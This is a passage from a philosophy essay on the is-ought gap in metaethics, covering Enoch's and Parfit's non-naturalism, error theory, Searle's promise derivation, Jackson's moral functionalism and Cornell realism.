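Many people will suspect that the first premise is wishful thinking. A man lost in the desert may need to believe that there is water ahead in order to keep walking, but his need is no evidence of water. Enoch replies that the same suspicion applies to our belief in electrons. Nothing guarantees that the universe suits our need for explanations, yet we trust our best ones. He thinks we are entitled to do so because we can't give up explaining things, just as we can't give up deliberating. This makes the premise less odd, but explanations in physics have a record of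 successful predictions, and deliberation has nothing quite like it.

The word "irreducibly" in the third premise causes more trouble. The woman needs there to be a right answer, but it isn't obvious why that answer couldn't be a complicated natural fact about her father's needs and her own. Enoch has to say that no natural fact would be the kind of answer she is looking for, which is the "just too different" intuition again. In *Perspective Lost?*, Fischer makes a similar complaint about the related argument that non-natural entities are part of the best explanation of what ethical deliberation is like. He thinks its defenders ignore empirical evidence about deliberation because they already take ethics to be "just too different", and that their reasoning is circular without an independent argument for this.

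### Parfit's truths without ontology

Enoch accepts that his theory adds something to the world. Parfit thought it is true, in the strongest sense, that some acts are wrong, but that such truths add nothing to what exists. He compared them to truths of mathematics. It is true that there is a prime number between 20 and 25, but we needn't think that the number 23 exists in some part of reality that physicists have overlooked. Some other non-naturalists also do not think normative properties exist metaphysically, as Suikkanen notes in *Non-Naturalism and Reference*.

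Parfit's version makes fewer metaphysical commitments, but it isn't clear how much of the metaphysical gap it preserves. Bedke reads Parfit's later exchange with the naturalist Peter Railton as granting that, in robust metaphysical terms, normative properties can be identical with certain natural ones. On this reading, Parfit claims only that they differ in some minimal sense of "property". Bedke thinks this is too close to the claim that normative and natural concepts differ, which hardly anyone disputes. He admits that some of Parfit's distinctions puzzle him, but if he has understood them, only Enoch offers a difference in the world that could explain the difference in our concepts.

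### Does the intuition explain the conceptual gap?

Logic alone explains the logical gap, so we don't need Enoch's normative facts there. His theory is more useful for explaining the conceptual gap. If normative facts are of a different kind from natural ones, and our words reflect this, we should not expect to find a definition of "ought" in natural terms.

A critic may object that this is circular. We infer that the facts differ from how far apart our concepts seem, and then explain the distance between the concepts by the difference between the facts. This isn't necessarily a fault, since we reason the same way when we infer rain from wet streets. But it does mean that the intuition can support non-naturalism only if non-naturalism explains it better than rival views do. Enoch cannot simply treat the intuition as an observation that the facts differ.

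The explanation is also incomplete, because two properties can be different even when a truth of meaning lets us infer that something has one from its having the other. Being scarlet is a different property from being red, since tomatoes can be red without being scarlet, but anyone who understands the words can infer that a scarlet coat is red. A difference in category doesn't obviously prevent such inferences either. From "There are exactly three apples in the bowl" it seems to follow, by meaning, that the number of apples in the bowl is three, although apples and numbers are very different kinds of thing. So even if normative facts are very different from natural ones, this doesn't yet explain why there are no analytic bridge principles. Enoch needs to add something about how our concepts present normative facts to us.

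Bedke suggests what this might be. He calls his proposal the Argument from Normative Transparency:

1. Normative concepts present the properties they ascribe as having a certain nature, which we can describe only in normative terms, for example as inherent, authoritative guidance.
2. Natural properties have a nature that we need not describe in normative terms.
3. So our concepts exclude any identity between a normative property and a natural one.

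The first premise is a strong claim. Most concepts, like that of water, don't show us the nature of what they are about. Pain may be an exception, since some philosophers think that we know what pain is simply by feeling it. Bedke considers whether we might similarly know what wrongness is by having thoughts about it. If we did, the open question would be unlike the question whether water is H2O, because we would already know the nature of wrongness and could see that it wasn't natural.

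Bedke calls this the best way to develop Parfit's objection but doubts that the premise is true. Pain is a state of mind, while wrongness is supposed to belong to actions, so it is harder to see how merely thinking about wrongness could reveal its nature. Careful people have also examined their own moral thinking and found no such revelation. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that the moral "ought" had only a "mesmeric force", left over from a way of thinking that no longer made sense. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons concluded that we can't learn by introspection whether moral experience is even about properties in the world.

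A non-naturalist can argue from the best explanation instead of from introspection. One explanation of why we think of reasons as having authority over us is that they do have it and our concepts reflect this. Bedke finds it hard to see how naturalists could do better with their usual metaphors, such as "projecting" or "gilding", unless they describe a mechanism by which our attitudes give our concepts this character. But he discusses a naturalist alternative in other work, so he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

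### Other sources of the intuition

Copp (2020), in *Just too different*, offers an explanation of this kind. As we learn morality, we acquire certain ways of thinking about right and wrong. We also have a drive, often unconscious, to vindicate our ways of thinking. This drive leads us to think well of the people we love and ill of those we are angry with. According to Copp, it also inclines us to believe whatever would seem to vindicate the way we think about wrongness, and so we come to feel that wrongness can't be natural. But the drive doesn't track the truth, since someone who is angry with her brother will see him as selfish whether or not he is.

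Non-naturalists can reply that a drive this pervasive presumably affects naturalists too, who may want to vindicate a scientific picture of the world. They can also reply that Copp's explanation could be awkward for him. If only non-natural facts would really vindicate our ordinary moral thinking, naturalism implies that this thinking is mistaken, and Copp would be closer to error theory than he wants to be. He can avoid this because he says only that such facts would *seemingly* vindicate it, but he then has to show that natural facts would vindicate it just as well. His account weakens the intuition as evidence, but it gives no positive reason to think that wrongness is natural.

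Expressivists have a simpler account of where the intuition comes from. *Naturalism and Normativity* describes Hare and Blackburn as holding that all facts are descriptive and that normative language adds prescriptions to them. Suppose we know that either the butler or the cook did it, and that it wasn't the butler. On this view, there is no further fact that this justifies concluding that it was the cook, only something like a command to reason that way. So expressivists can agree with Enoch that "ought" differs from "is", but say that he has mistaken a difference between two states of mind for one between two kinds of fact.

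Parfit (2006), in *Normativity*, responds to this with a story Hare told. A young Swiss guest of Hare's read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express concern about it, and then asked whose concern that was. The young man was concerned about several things, as nearly everyone is, so he could not seriously mean that nothing mattered. Parfit thinks Hare cured his guest by changing the subject. The guest knew he cared about things but worried that none of them were worth caring about. Hare could not reassure him that suffering really does matter, because Hare said he didn't understand what this would mean.

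Parfit seems right about what the guest meant. This counts against Hare, who thought that objectivists and their opponents were describing the same experience in different words. It counts less against Blackburn, who will say that suffering matters, and would matter even if nobody cared about it, but regard saying so as a further expression of concern. People mean to talk about something beyond their attitudes, but that doesn't show that it exists.

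### What kind of authority?

Väyrynen asks the non-naturalist what sort of authority natural facts are supposed to lack. If this authority only means that people who break a rule are open to criticism, etiquette has it too, and nobody thinks etiquette is non-natural. If it means that every possible rational agent necessarily has a reason to be moral, naturalists may well have trouble explaining it, but this is a philosophical theory, not a starting point everyone has to accept. Many naturalists say instead that human psychology and social life give almost all of us reasons to be moral. An ideally coherent Caligula might have none, but Väyrynen doesn't see why his existence would make morality less important for the rest of us.

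Väyrynen then considers an intermediate notion, that of what we ought to do all things considered when morality requires one thing and self-interest another. He suggests that a person who judges what they ought to do in this sense believes that some option ranks highly on whichever ordering gives a non-arbitrary way of choosing. He sees nothing in such a belief that poses a problem for naturalism.

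But there are endless ways of ordering our options, some of them arbitrary. A non-naturalist will want to know what makes one of them *the* ordering to go by, and saying that it isn't arbitrary seems to mean only that we have reason to use it. Väyrynen grants that it remains an open question whether any natural property fits his description. He has shown that naturalists can make sense of the thought, but not that a natural fact could make it true.

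### An argument that may prove too much

Francén and Moberger raise a different problem. They let Enoch and Parfit keep the intuition and ask what "natural" means in it. Suppose that a natural fact is one that we can discover by observation and experiment. Then there are plenty of non-natural facts that have nothing to do with ethics, such as the fact that seven is prime. Metaphysicians also disagree about whether particles arranged in the shape of a chair make up a further object, the chair, and no experiment could settle this. Facts like these are just as silent about what we ought to do as facts about electric charge. So we can continue the original argument:

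4. Normative facts are just too different from other non-natural facts.
5. If they are just too different from other non-natural facts, they are not non-natural facts.
6. So normative facts are neither natural nor non-natural, which means that there are none.

The same thing happens if we define natural facts as those that have effects, since the fact that seven is prime has none. It doesn't happen with Parfit's rivers. Rivers are too different from sonnets to be sonnets, but they are similar to some other things, such as brooks and waterfalls. Normative facts don't seem to be similar to any other kind of fact in this way.

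One could object that "non-natural" is only a label for whatever facts remain after we list the natural ones, so we should expect them to be varied. Francén and Moberger answer by imagining an animal that breathes fire. We can't conclude that it isn't a mammal just because no known mammal breathes fire, since no known bird or reptile does either. Being a mammal has no bearing on whether an animal breathes fire. Likewise, they think, whether a fact has effects is no evidence of whether it has authority over us.

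The non-naturalist's best reply is that normative facts are *sui generis*, a class of their own. Francén and Moberger allow that the intuition might show this, and so might count against most of the naturalist theories that people actually defend. They deny that it shows whether this class is part of the natural world. Enoch could look for other evidence on that question, for example that we don't seem to learn moral principles by experiment.

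If normative facts form a class of their own, that may be enough to explain the conceptual gap. But then a naturalist who believes in a special class of natural facts, which only normative words can describe, has the same explanation as Enoch. The gap would give us no reason to prefer either view to the other.

### The same concepts without the facts

Error theorists such as Pigden can accept nearly everything Enoch believes about moral concepts. J. L. Mackie, whose *Ethics* (1977) is the best-known defence of error theory, thought that in making moral judgements we claim to describe objective requirements unlike anything else in the world. He concluded that no such requirements exist, partly because they would be so strange.

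The word "witch" shows how this can explain the conceptual gap. However fully you describe a woman's cats, herbs and quarrels with the neighbours, it does not follow from the meanings of the words that she is a witch, because a witch has magical powers and you have mentioned none. This explanation relies on what "witch" means, and it works even though there has never been a witch. Similarly, if "wrong" means something like *contrary to a non-natural requirement*, then no natural description of an act entails, by meaning alone, that the act is wrong, whether or not there are any such requirements.

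On this account, the conceptual gap has one exception. If there are no non-natural requirements, it follows that nothing is wrong, just as it follows that there are no witches if there is no magic. That looks like a conceptual inference from an "is" to a conclusion about morality. Enoch would also have to accept it if he thinks wrongness is non-natural by definition. This may do little harm, because the conclusion doesn't tell anyone what to do, but it means the gap may not hold for every sentence that contains a moral word.

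A cognitivist can therefore explain most of the conceptual gap without believing in any non-natural facts. Enoch needs his argument from deliberation, or something like it, to show that such facts exist. He can also say that we are more certain that torture is wrong than we could be of any theory about what the world contains. Parfit agreed with the error theorists that much depends on whether such facts exist, since he thought nothing would matter if there were no irreducibly normative truths.

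Error theorists, for their part, have to explain why nearly everyone believes in requirements that, in their view, don't exist. Mackie answered that people project their attitudes and social demands onto the world and then mistake them for features of it. Expressivists give a similar account of the origin of moral thinking, but Mackie, unlike them, held that the result is a belief and that it is false.

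## Analytic naturalism and the denial of a gap

Non-cognitivists, Moore and Enoch all try to explain why the meanings of moral words never let us infer a moral conclusion from non-moral facts. Analytic naturalists reply that these meanings sometimes do, because moral words have definitions in non-moral terms.

Suikkanen's *Naturalism in Metaethics* (2016) describes how Moore's open question argument led philosophers to reject the simplest of these definitions. Philosophers have since proposed others, including an attempt to define all the moral words at once.

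None of this conflicts with the logical version of Hume's law, which does not rule out inferences that depend on definitions. Pigden suggests that anyone who has an analytic bridge principle should produce it rather than argue about what best explains the gap.

### Searle's derivation from a promise

The best-known attempt to do this is John Searle's article *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964). Searle starts with a report of what somebody said and ends with what he ought to do:

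1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Searle fills in the steps with premises that he takes to be either ordinary facts or true by meaning. To get from 1 to 2, he adds that Jones was speaking seriously, knew what he was saying and so on, and that anyone who says these words in such conditions makes a promise. To get from 2 to 3, he adds that promising *is* placing oneself under an obligation. For the last two steps, he adds that, other things being equal, people who place themselves under an obligation are under one and ought to do what they are under an obligation to do, and that other things are equal in Jones's case. Searle claims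 that the premises containing moral words are analytic. He is not challenging the logical gap, since his argument relies on those premises.

The phrase "other things are equal" is one place where a moral judgement could enter the argument. If Jones needs the money for his daughter's medicine, we have to weigh his duties against each other before we can say what he ought to do. Searle answers that in an ordinary case nobody has given such a reason not to pay, and that a critic who still objects can move the phrase into the conclusion. The conclusion would then be "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars", which is still an "ought" statement.

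Hare made a more serious objection in *The Promising Game* (1964). Baseball has a rule that in certain circumstances a player is out and has to leave the field. A spectator can report this rule without thinking that anyone really has to do anything. The rule of promising is that people who say "I promise" in the right conditions are obliged to do what they said. According to Hare, a person who accepts this rule, and doesn't merely report that others accept it, already believes that people ought to keep their promises. That is a moral principle, so Searle has derived one "ought" from another.

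Searle replied, most fully in *Speech Acts* (1969), that Hare confuses whether we should have the institution of promising with what Jones committed himself to by using it. Someone who thinks promising is a bad institution can still make a promise and so come to owe five dollars. Searle also thought that critics who treat "promise" as a mere report of other people's rules would have to treat other words the same way, since even making a statement commits the speaker to its truth. He thought these critics would eventually have to give up using language in earnest.

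It isn't clear that they would. In some societies a gentleman who received a challenge in the proper form was obliged to fight a duel. A historian can know all the rules of duelling, use the word "challenge" correctly, and deny that the man ought to have fought, apparently without making any linguistic mistake. By analogy, the facts about Jones entail only that he ought to pay *according to the rules of promising*, much as a bishop in chess ought to move diagonally. A defender of Hume's law can accept that conclusion, since it only describes some rules. If Searle means that Jones really ought to pay, he needs to say why the rules of promising bind people and the rules of duelling don't. He is right that Jones is in a poor position to reject rules he invoked on purpose. But the principle that people ought to follow rules they have invoked on purpose looks like a moral one, so Hare seems to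 have the stronger argument here.

### Geach and Foot on "good"

Peter Geach thought that Moore had misunderstood the grammar of "good". In *Good and Evil* (1956) he pointed out that a red car is a car and is red, and that someone could see from far off that it was red without seeing that it was a car. But a small elephant is small only *for an elephant*, and Geach thought "good" worked like "small". We can't say whether something is good until we know what kind of thing it is, and once we know that, the facts may settle whether it is good. A knife is for cutting, so a knife too blunt to cut anything is a bad knife. MacIntyre later gave the similar example of a watch that keeps poor time and is too heavy to carry.

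Philippa Foot applied this idea to people. In *Moral Beliefs* (1958), she argued that everyone has reason to want courage and temperance, just as everyone has reason to want the use of their hands and eyes, whatever else they want. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she compared moral judgements with judgements about plants and animals. In her view, an oak with shallow roots is defective because oaks need deep roots to stand up. Human beings need to be able to rely on each other's word, so a person who breaks promises is defective too. *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay 2007) discusses Foot under the heading of nonsubjectivist naturalism, the kind that does not base morality on people's desires.

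The step from knives to people is hard to defend. Nobody made human beings for a purpose, and some traits that have helped them survive, such as hostility to strangers, are ones Foot would not call virtues. She therefore has to choose which features of human life set the standard, and it is difficult to see how she could do this without relying on moral views. Besides, a ruthless person might admit to being a poor specimen of humanity and still wonder why that should affect what she ought to do.

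### Finlay on ends

In *Confusion of Tongues* (2014), Stephen Finlay defends an analysis of "ought" that starts from sentences like "To catch the last train, you ought to leave now". Roughly, this means that you are more likely to catch the train if you leave now than if you do anything else, which is a plain fact about trains and the time. Finlay thinks that every "ought" is relative to some end in this way, and that with moral "oughts" speakers usually don't mention the end because they take it for granted.

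Finlay's view neatly explains why moral questions seem open. "Is pleasure good?" doesn't mention an end, so someone who has just settled it for one end can ask it again with another in mind. The drawback is that a gangster may be right that he ought to kill a witness, relative to the end of staying out of prison, while we are right that he ought not to, relative to the end of protecting people. Finlay says that when we tell the gangster flatly that he ought not to, we are pressing our end on him by speaking as if he shared it. That may well be what we are doing, but it means that the conflict is mainly between what we want and what he wants, much as Stevenson thought.

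### Jackson's moral functionalism

Frank Jackson tries to define all the moral words together. Jackson and Pettit (2023) argue in *Moral Functionalism* that these words get their meanings from their places in folk morality, a theory that ordinary people hold. Folk morality contains three sorts of platitude. *Input* clauses connect non-moral descriptions with moral ones (killing is typically wrong). *Internal role* clauses connect moral descriptions with each other (what is best is always permissible). *Output* clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour (people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians).

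A toy version with only two moral words, "right" and "wrong", and one platitude of each sort shows how the definitions work:

1. Causing pain for fun is wrong.
2. An act is right exactly when it is not wrong.
3. People who believe that an act is wrong are usually reluctant to do it.

The next step is to replace the moral words with variables and claim that something fits them. The result is known as a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey:

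*There are properties X and Y such that causing pain for fun has Y, an act has X exactly when it does not have Y, and people who believe that an act has Y are usually reluctant to do it.*

David Lewis, who developed this way of defining terms, compared it to a detective's story in which X and Y committed a murder together. We can follow the story and learn a good deal about X and Y before anyone tells us their names. Similarly, the Ramsey sentence describes two properties by their roles, without using a moral word. We can then define "right" as having the property in the first role. If *T(X, Y)* stands for everything in the Ramsey sentence after "such that", the definition is:

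*An act is right if and only if (∃X)(∃Y) [T(X, Y) and the act has X].*

The symbol ∃ means "there is". The definition of "wrong" is the same except that the act has Y.

Suppose we find out that only one pair of properties fits the toy theory, and that Y is the property of producing less happiness than some other act open to the agent. Suppose we also find out that closing a certain factory would produce as much happiness as anything else its owners could do. It follows that closing the factory is right. To infer this, we need facts about happiness and about what makes people reluctant, but no moral premise apart from the definition. The logical gap remains, because the inference depends on that definition.

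Because people's present moral opinions conflict, Jackson defines moral terms using *mature* folk morality, the theory people would end up with after debate and critical reflection (quoted in Robinson, *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*). Nobody has that theory yet, so Jackson can't derive an "ought" from an "is" himself, but he claims that somebody who had the theory and enough facts could.

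Jackson and Pettit's main argument for their view is based on how people argue about ethics. Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that we ought always to produce the most happiness, object that it would sometimes have us punish innocent people, that it leaves no room for acts that are permissible but less than the best, and that nobody could live by it. These objections concern input, internal role and output clauses respectively. If utilitarians could answer them all, there would be no further question whether utilitarianism was true. Moral functionalism explains why, since on this view utilitarians would have found the properties that fit the meanings of the moral words. The argument is suggestive, but a non-naturalist who thinks that our considered judgements are our best evidence about non-natural facts would expect people to argue in the same way.

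Moral functionalism does not guarantee that anything is right or wrong. If the output clause required that nobody could believe an act right without wanting someone to do it, there might be no property that fitted the role, in which case error theorists would be correct. Jackson and Pettit prefer a less demanding clause. When physicists split the atom, they relaxed the requirement that atoms be indivisible rather than conclude that there were no atoms. Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, similarly holds that an imperfect occupant of a colour role can deserve the name "quite well enough".

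### The permutation problem

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith raised a difficulty for definitions of this sort, though he was not hostile to the general project. He later recalled that he had followed Jackson, Lewis and others in analysing folk moral concepts and then asking whether anything falls under them.

Suppose the toy theory contained only its second platitude, that an act is right exactly when it is not wrong. Replacing the moral words with variables leaves only the claim that an act has X exactly when it does not have Y. We could then swap "right" and "wrong" and the theory would fit just as well. Since the two words differ in meaning, the theory must have left something out.

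Smith's example is colour. Much of what we know about colours is how they relate to each other, for instance that orange lies between red and yellow. If we replace all the colour words with variables, we get a pattern of relations, and we may be able to shift every colour round the colour wheel without changing the pattern. Adding that red things look red to normal people in daylight doesn't solve the problem, because "looks red" contains a colour word, and once we replace that too, everything we have said about red is equally true of yellow. Smith thought the same could happen with moral words if we learn them largely from examples and explain them largely in terms of one another. He concluded that a good analysis need not get rid of every normative word. He analyses a right act as one that we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational.

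Jackson and Pettit can reply that folk morality also has input and output clauses. In the toy theory, "Causing pain for fun is wrong" prevents the swap, because causing pain for fun is not right.

Preventing the swap is not enough, because more than one pair of properties can still fit the toy theory. Suppose people are usually reluctant to produce less happiness than they could, and also reluctant to harm anyone or break a promise. Then two pairs fit. In one, Y is producing less happiness than one could, and in the other, Y is harming someone or breaking a promise. Imagine Anna breaks a promise to have lunch with a friend so that she can sit with a lonely neighbour, and this produces the most happiness. Under the definition, her act is right because it has the X of the first pair, and wrong because it has the Y of the second. This contradicts the second platitude. If we change the definition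 to require that exactly one pair fit, the contradiction disappears, but then no act is right or wrong.

Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects to Jackson's full theory on the grounds that its definitions assume that exactly one set of properties satisfies folk morality. If folk morality is weak enough for us to be sure that something satisfies it, it may be weak enough for several sets to do so. Accepting imperfect occupants makes the problem worse, because more candidates will then be good enough.

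The obvious remedy is to add platitudes until only one set of properties fits. Folk morality has a great many, and each may rule out some candidates. However, many of the useful ones contain further evaluative words. "Breaking a promise is wrong unless you have a good enough reason" would help with Anna's case if we knew which reasons were good enough, but "good enough" also needs a variable. Even "Killing is typically wrong" does not specify which killings are the exceptions. So the permutation problem does not refute moral functionalism, but it does mean that functionalists need many precise platitudes free of evaluative words. They have not yet written out enough of them to show that so many exist.

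### Why moral questions still seem open

Analytic naturalists think that people know the meanings of moral words in much the way that English speakers know to say "a big red car" and not "a red big car", though few could state the rule. A child learns which acts count as wrong, how to reason about them and how people react to them, without being able to state the theory behind this. A correct definition could therefore come as a surprise, and this is also the usual answer to the paradox of analysis. In *On ethical naturalism and the philosophy of language*, Jackson connects that paradox with a puzzle about ethical naturalism and offers the network of platitudes as the solution. He rejects the more popular solution, which appeals to the causes of our use of a word.

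Yablo's *Red, Bitter, Best*, a review of Jackson's *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), quotes Jackson on the open question. Jackson says we should expect moral questions to seem open for now, because people are still working out folk morality. Once they have finished, he says, anyone who still thinks a property could fit the role of rightness perfectly and yet not be rightness is suffering from a "hangover" from Platonism, and we can refuse to concede the point.

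Yablo is not satisfied with either reply. He points out that future moralists could go wrong, for example by giving in to self-interest or relying on bad analogies, and that nothing in our present morality commits us to accepting whatever they conclude. We would defer at most to people who had thought things through carefully and *reasonably*. But "reasonable" is an evaluative word. If Jackson defines it in the same way as the other evaluative words, a development is reasonable if it meets the standard of reasonableness in the theory it leads to. A community that grew steadily more dogmatic might end up with a theory on which dogmatism was reasonable, and its development would then count as reasonable by this test.

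Jackson could drop the word "reasonable" and appeal to what people would in fact come to believe. The definition would then be descriptive, but we could sensibly ask whether those people were right, and further debate among them would not settle this. Robinson similarly worries that what matters may be how folk morality *should* develop, and that a functionalist then has to say what separates a genuine mature morality from a bogus one. He adds that ordinary people must already be committed to the standards for telling them apart, or the result won't be an account of what they mean now.

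These objections seem the most damaging because they show that a definition meant to contain no evaluative words still needs one. To do without it, Jackson would need a purely factual test of good moral reasoning that even people with unusual moral views accept, and he has not supplied one.

### Disagreement between competent speakers

The worry that definitions leave no room for moral disagreement is older than Moore's book. The Aristotelian Society's *Virtual Issue No. 3* (2015) reprints an 1891 discussion in which Sidgwick complained that attempts to reduce "ought" to matters of fact often imply that moral judgements never really conflict. Samuel Alexander replied that this is true only of definitions in terms of what individuals judge or desire, and that definitions in terms of how a society functions allow people to disagree.

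Moral functionalism is not about individual desires either, but it can still imply that people who seem to disagree do not. If a theory of right and wrong gives moral words their meanings, two people with different theories mean different things by those words. Robinson compares two disputes. In one, Argle complains that the hotel room has no sofa, only a divan, and Bargle insists that a divan is a sofa. They mean different things by "sofa", and there is nothing more to argue about. In the other, Argle says that assisted dying is always wrong because human life is sacrosanct on his concept of what is right. Bargle says that it is often right because his concept is mainly about well-being and respect for autonomy. If we take them at their word, they are also talking past each other, yet they plainly seem to disagree.

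Jackson and Pettit hope that people like Argle and Bargle would agree in the end. They point out that philosophers keep publishing arguments about ethics, which suggests that they expect to convince someone. Yablo thinks this shows only that we hope to find some basis for agreement. If that hope fails, Jackson and Pettit accept that some moral disputes are merely verbal.

Some analytic naturalists deny that the possibility of people meaning different things by "morally good" is a special problem for them. What a person means by a word is always an empirical question, as it is when compiling a Croatian dictionary, so any theory has to allow for this possibility. They also reject the idea that meanings stay fixed whatever verdicts people give. Two people can disagree about which substances are poisonous, but only if they agree on what it takes to be poisonous.

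The comparison with poison is not entirely fair to their opponents, since people who argue about ethics often disagree about what it takes for an act to be right. A non-cognitivist can also translate moral words more easily. To translate a Croatian word as "good", she has to find out whether Croatians use it to express approval, which they may do even if they approve of very different things. A functionalist needs them to share many platitudes about which things are good. (Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment originally aimed at Cornell realism, raises a similar difficulty.) Yablo adds that in moral arguments we conclude only as a last resort that the other person means something different by "right". If our theory fixed what "right" means, a dissident who challenged it would merely be misusing the word, and we don't usually think of moral reformers that way.

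Some analytic naturalists have recently given a bolder reply. They say disagreement is a matter of people's attitudes, so people can disagree even when they mean different things by their words and don't contradict each other. On this view, Argle and Bargle disagree because one is against letting doctors help people to die and the other is for it. Robinson's own position, quasi-relativism, also allows for a kind of real disagreement between people with different moral concepts. He thinks there is sometimes no neutral standpoint from which to say who is right.

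This reply borrows much from Stevenson, but it keeps the claim that moral judgements are beliefs. It also changes what it means to deny the conceptual gap. Argle and Bargle could start from the same facts and correctly infer, respectively, that assisted dying is wrong in Argle's sense of the word and right in Bargle's. Both would have derived a moral conclusion from an "is", and they could accept each other's derivations without getting any closer to agreeing about what the law should allow.

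## Cornell realism and identities found by inquiry

Analytic naturalists have struggled to produce a definition of "right" or "good" that other people accept. Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink think naturalists never needed one. They believe that goodness is a natural property and that we learn about it by studying human beings and how they live. They doubt that anybody will find out what goodness is by reflecting on the word "good", just as chemists did not find out what water is by reflecting on the word "water". Philosophers call this view Cornell realism, after the university where Boyd and Sturgeon taught.

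Cornell realists therefore accept the conceptual gap but deny the metaphysical one. As *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* explains, they reject Moore's inference from the claim that "good" has no natural definition to the claim that goodness is not a natural property.

Suppose inquiry showed that goodness is the property of meeting human needs in some particular way. We could then infer that a new clinic is good from the fact that it meets needs in that way. But we would be relying on the premise that goodness is this property, and that premise contains a moral word and isn't true by meaning alone. So the inference would not violate either version of Hume's law.

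### How a word can refer without a definition

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) starts from science. John Locke thought that people sort substances by how they look and feel. He feared that this would make a general science of chemistry impossible, because appearances need not match the hidden structure that explains how substances behave. Boyd agrees that science needs categories that match this structure, and he concludes that many words have "natural definitions", which researchers discover and may have to revise.

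If speakers don't know the definition of a word, something else must connect the word to what it refers to. Boyd thinks the connection is causal. Roughly, a word refers to a property if there are causal mechanisms that tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. In the case of water, people can recognise easy samples, teach each other true things about it and consult experts about difficult samples. In this way H2O influenced what people said using the word "water" long before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Boyd calls this influence *regulating* the use of the word.

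Regulation leaves room for serious mistakes. Boyd points out that Newton's followers were talking about mass and energy even though they were badly wrong about space and time. Two communities can also define a word differently and still refer to the same thing.

Boyd goes further than he needs to by doubting that there are any significant conceptual truths, about morality or anything else. If he is right, the conceptual gap is as unremarkable as the logical one, since "hedgehog" and "health" would have no analytic definitions either.

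### Goodness as a cluster of human goods

A formula like H2O gives necessary and sufficient conditions, but Boyd thinks many natural definitions are looser. A healthy person usually has features such as energy, a good appetite and wounds that heal quickly. These tend to occur together, partly because each helps maintain the others. A person can lack one and still be healthy, and in some borderline cases there is no fact about whether someone is healthy. Yet health is real, and doctors make discoveries about it. Boyd calls properties like this *homeostatic clusters*. Biological species are his main example. Their members resemble each other imperfectly, interbreeding helps keep them alike, and evolution guarantees that some populations fall between two species.

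Boyd suggests that moral goodness is a cluster too. People have physical needs, and probably also needs for friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art and recreation. In moderation, the things that satisfy these needs support each other. Certain social conditions, probably including mutual respect, democracy and access to education, also help hold these goods together. An action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes the goods or those conditions. Boyd compares moral practice to designing a car. Economy, performance and comfort can conflict, so a good engineer balances them and looks for inventions that allow more of each.

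On this account, we learn about goodness partly from history. Boyd thinks nobody could have understood how democracy contributes to human good before the first limited democracies existed. He also thinks people saw how peculiar slavery was only after those early democracies had been tried.

Boyd also has to show that this cluster regulates our use of "good". His evidence is that people can recognise many of their own and other people's needs, which evolution makes unsurprising, and that their moral views have changed as they learned more about those needs. One objection is that most people have believed that goodness depends on God's will. Boyd replies that biologists before Darwin attributed the structure of animals to God and still learned a great deal about anatomy. Another objection is that the doctrine of the divine right of kings served aristocrats, not human well-being. Boyd thinks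 the doctrine could be useful to kings only because talk of rights usually had some connection with ordinary people's needs.

These replies make it plausible that human needs have influenced moral language. But obedience, purity and loyalty to one's own group have influenced it too, and Boyd doesn't show that needs regulate it while the others are only sources of error. He presents his theory of goodness as a worked example and does not claim to have proved it.

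### Sturgeon on Hitler's depravity

The water analogy shows only that goodness *could* be a natural property. Sturgeon tried to give a positive reason to think that moral properties belong to the natural world, namely that they explain events.

He was answering Gilbert Harman, who had compared two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of her observation includes the proton. Someone else sees children set fire to a cat and judges that this is wrong. Harman thought we could explain this judgment by the person's upbringing and psychology, without assuming that anything really is wrong.

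Sturgeon replied that we often use moral facts in explanations. For example, we might explain why Hitler started a war and ordered the murder of millions partly by his moral depravity, and explain our belief that he was depraved by what he did. Sturgeon tests such explanations by asking what would have happened if the moral fact had been different. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would not have done those things, so his depravity seems relevant. In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu mentions a similar example from Brink and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who thought that apartheid's injustice caused people to recognise it as unjust and so to protest.

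If Hitler's depravity consisted in his hatred and indifference to suffering, then both the depravity and those traits can explain what he did. Similarly, a doctor who says that a patient collapsed because of poor health can still be right after a colleague names the failing organ. This answers critics who may object that "depravity" adds nothing because the hatred and indifference already explain everything Hitler did.

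A bigger problem is that the test assumes some moral views. An error theorist thinks nobody is depraved, so when she imagines Hitler without any depravity, she imagines exactly the same man, who would have done the same things. Sturgeon accepted that he was relying on moral beliefs but pointed out that a physicist also needs a good deal of physics to recognise a proton. This is a fair answer to Harman, though physics has made successful predictions, and people who doubt all moral theories don't have to doubt anything with a comparable record.

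The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* notes that some philosophers think natural properties just are those with causal or explanatory power. If these philosophers are right, Sturgeon's examples would, if they succeed, show that depravity is natural. But non-cognitivists can also accept that Hitler acted as he did because he was depraved. An expressivist can take someone who says this to mean that certain traits moved Hitler, and to be condemning those traits by calling him "depraved". Sturgeon's examples therefore don't decide between Cornell realism and non-cognitivism.

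### Do Cornell realists claim a reduction?

The label "reductionist", often applied to naturalists, fits Cornell realists only in part. Boyd thinks goodness is probably a physical property but denies that it can be defined in the vocabulary of physics. On his view, something is physical if it is made of physical things and its causal powers depend on theirs, so goodness can be physical without such a definition.

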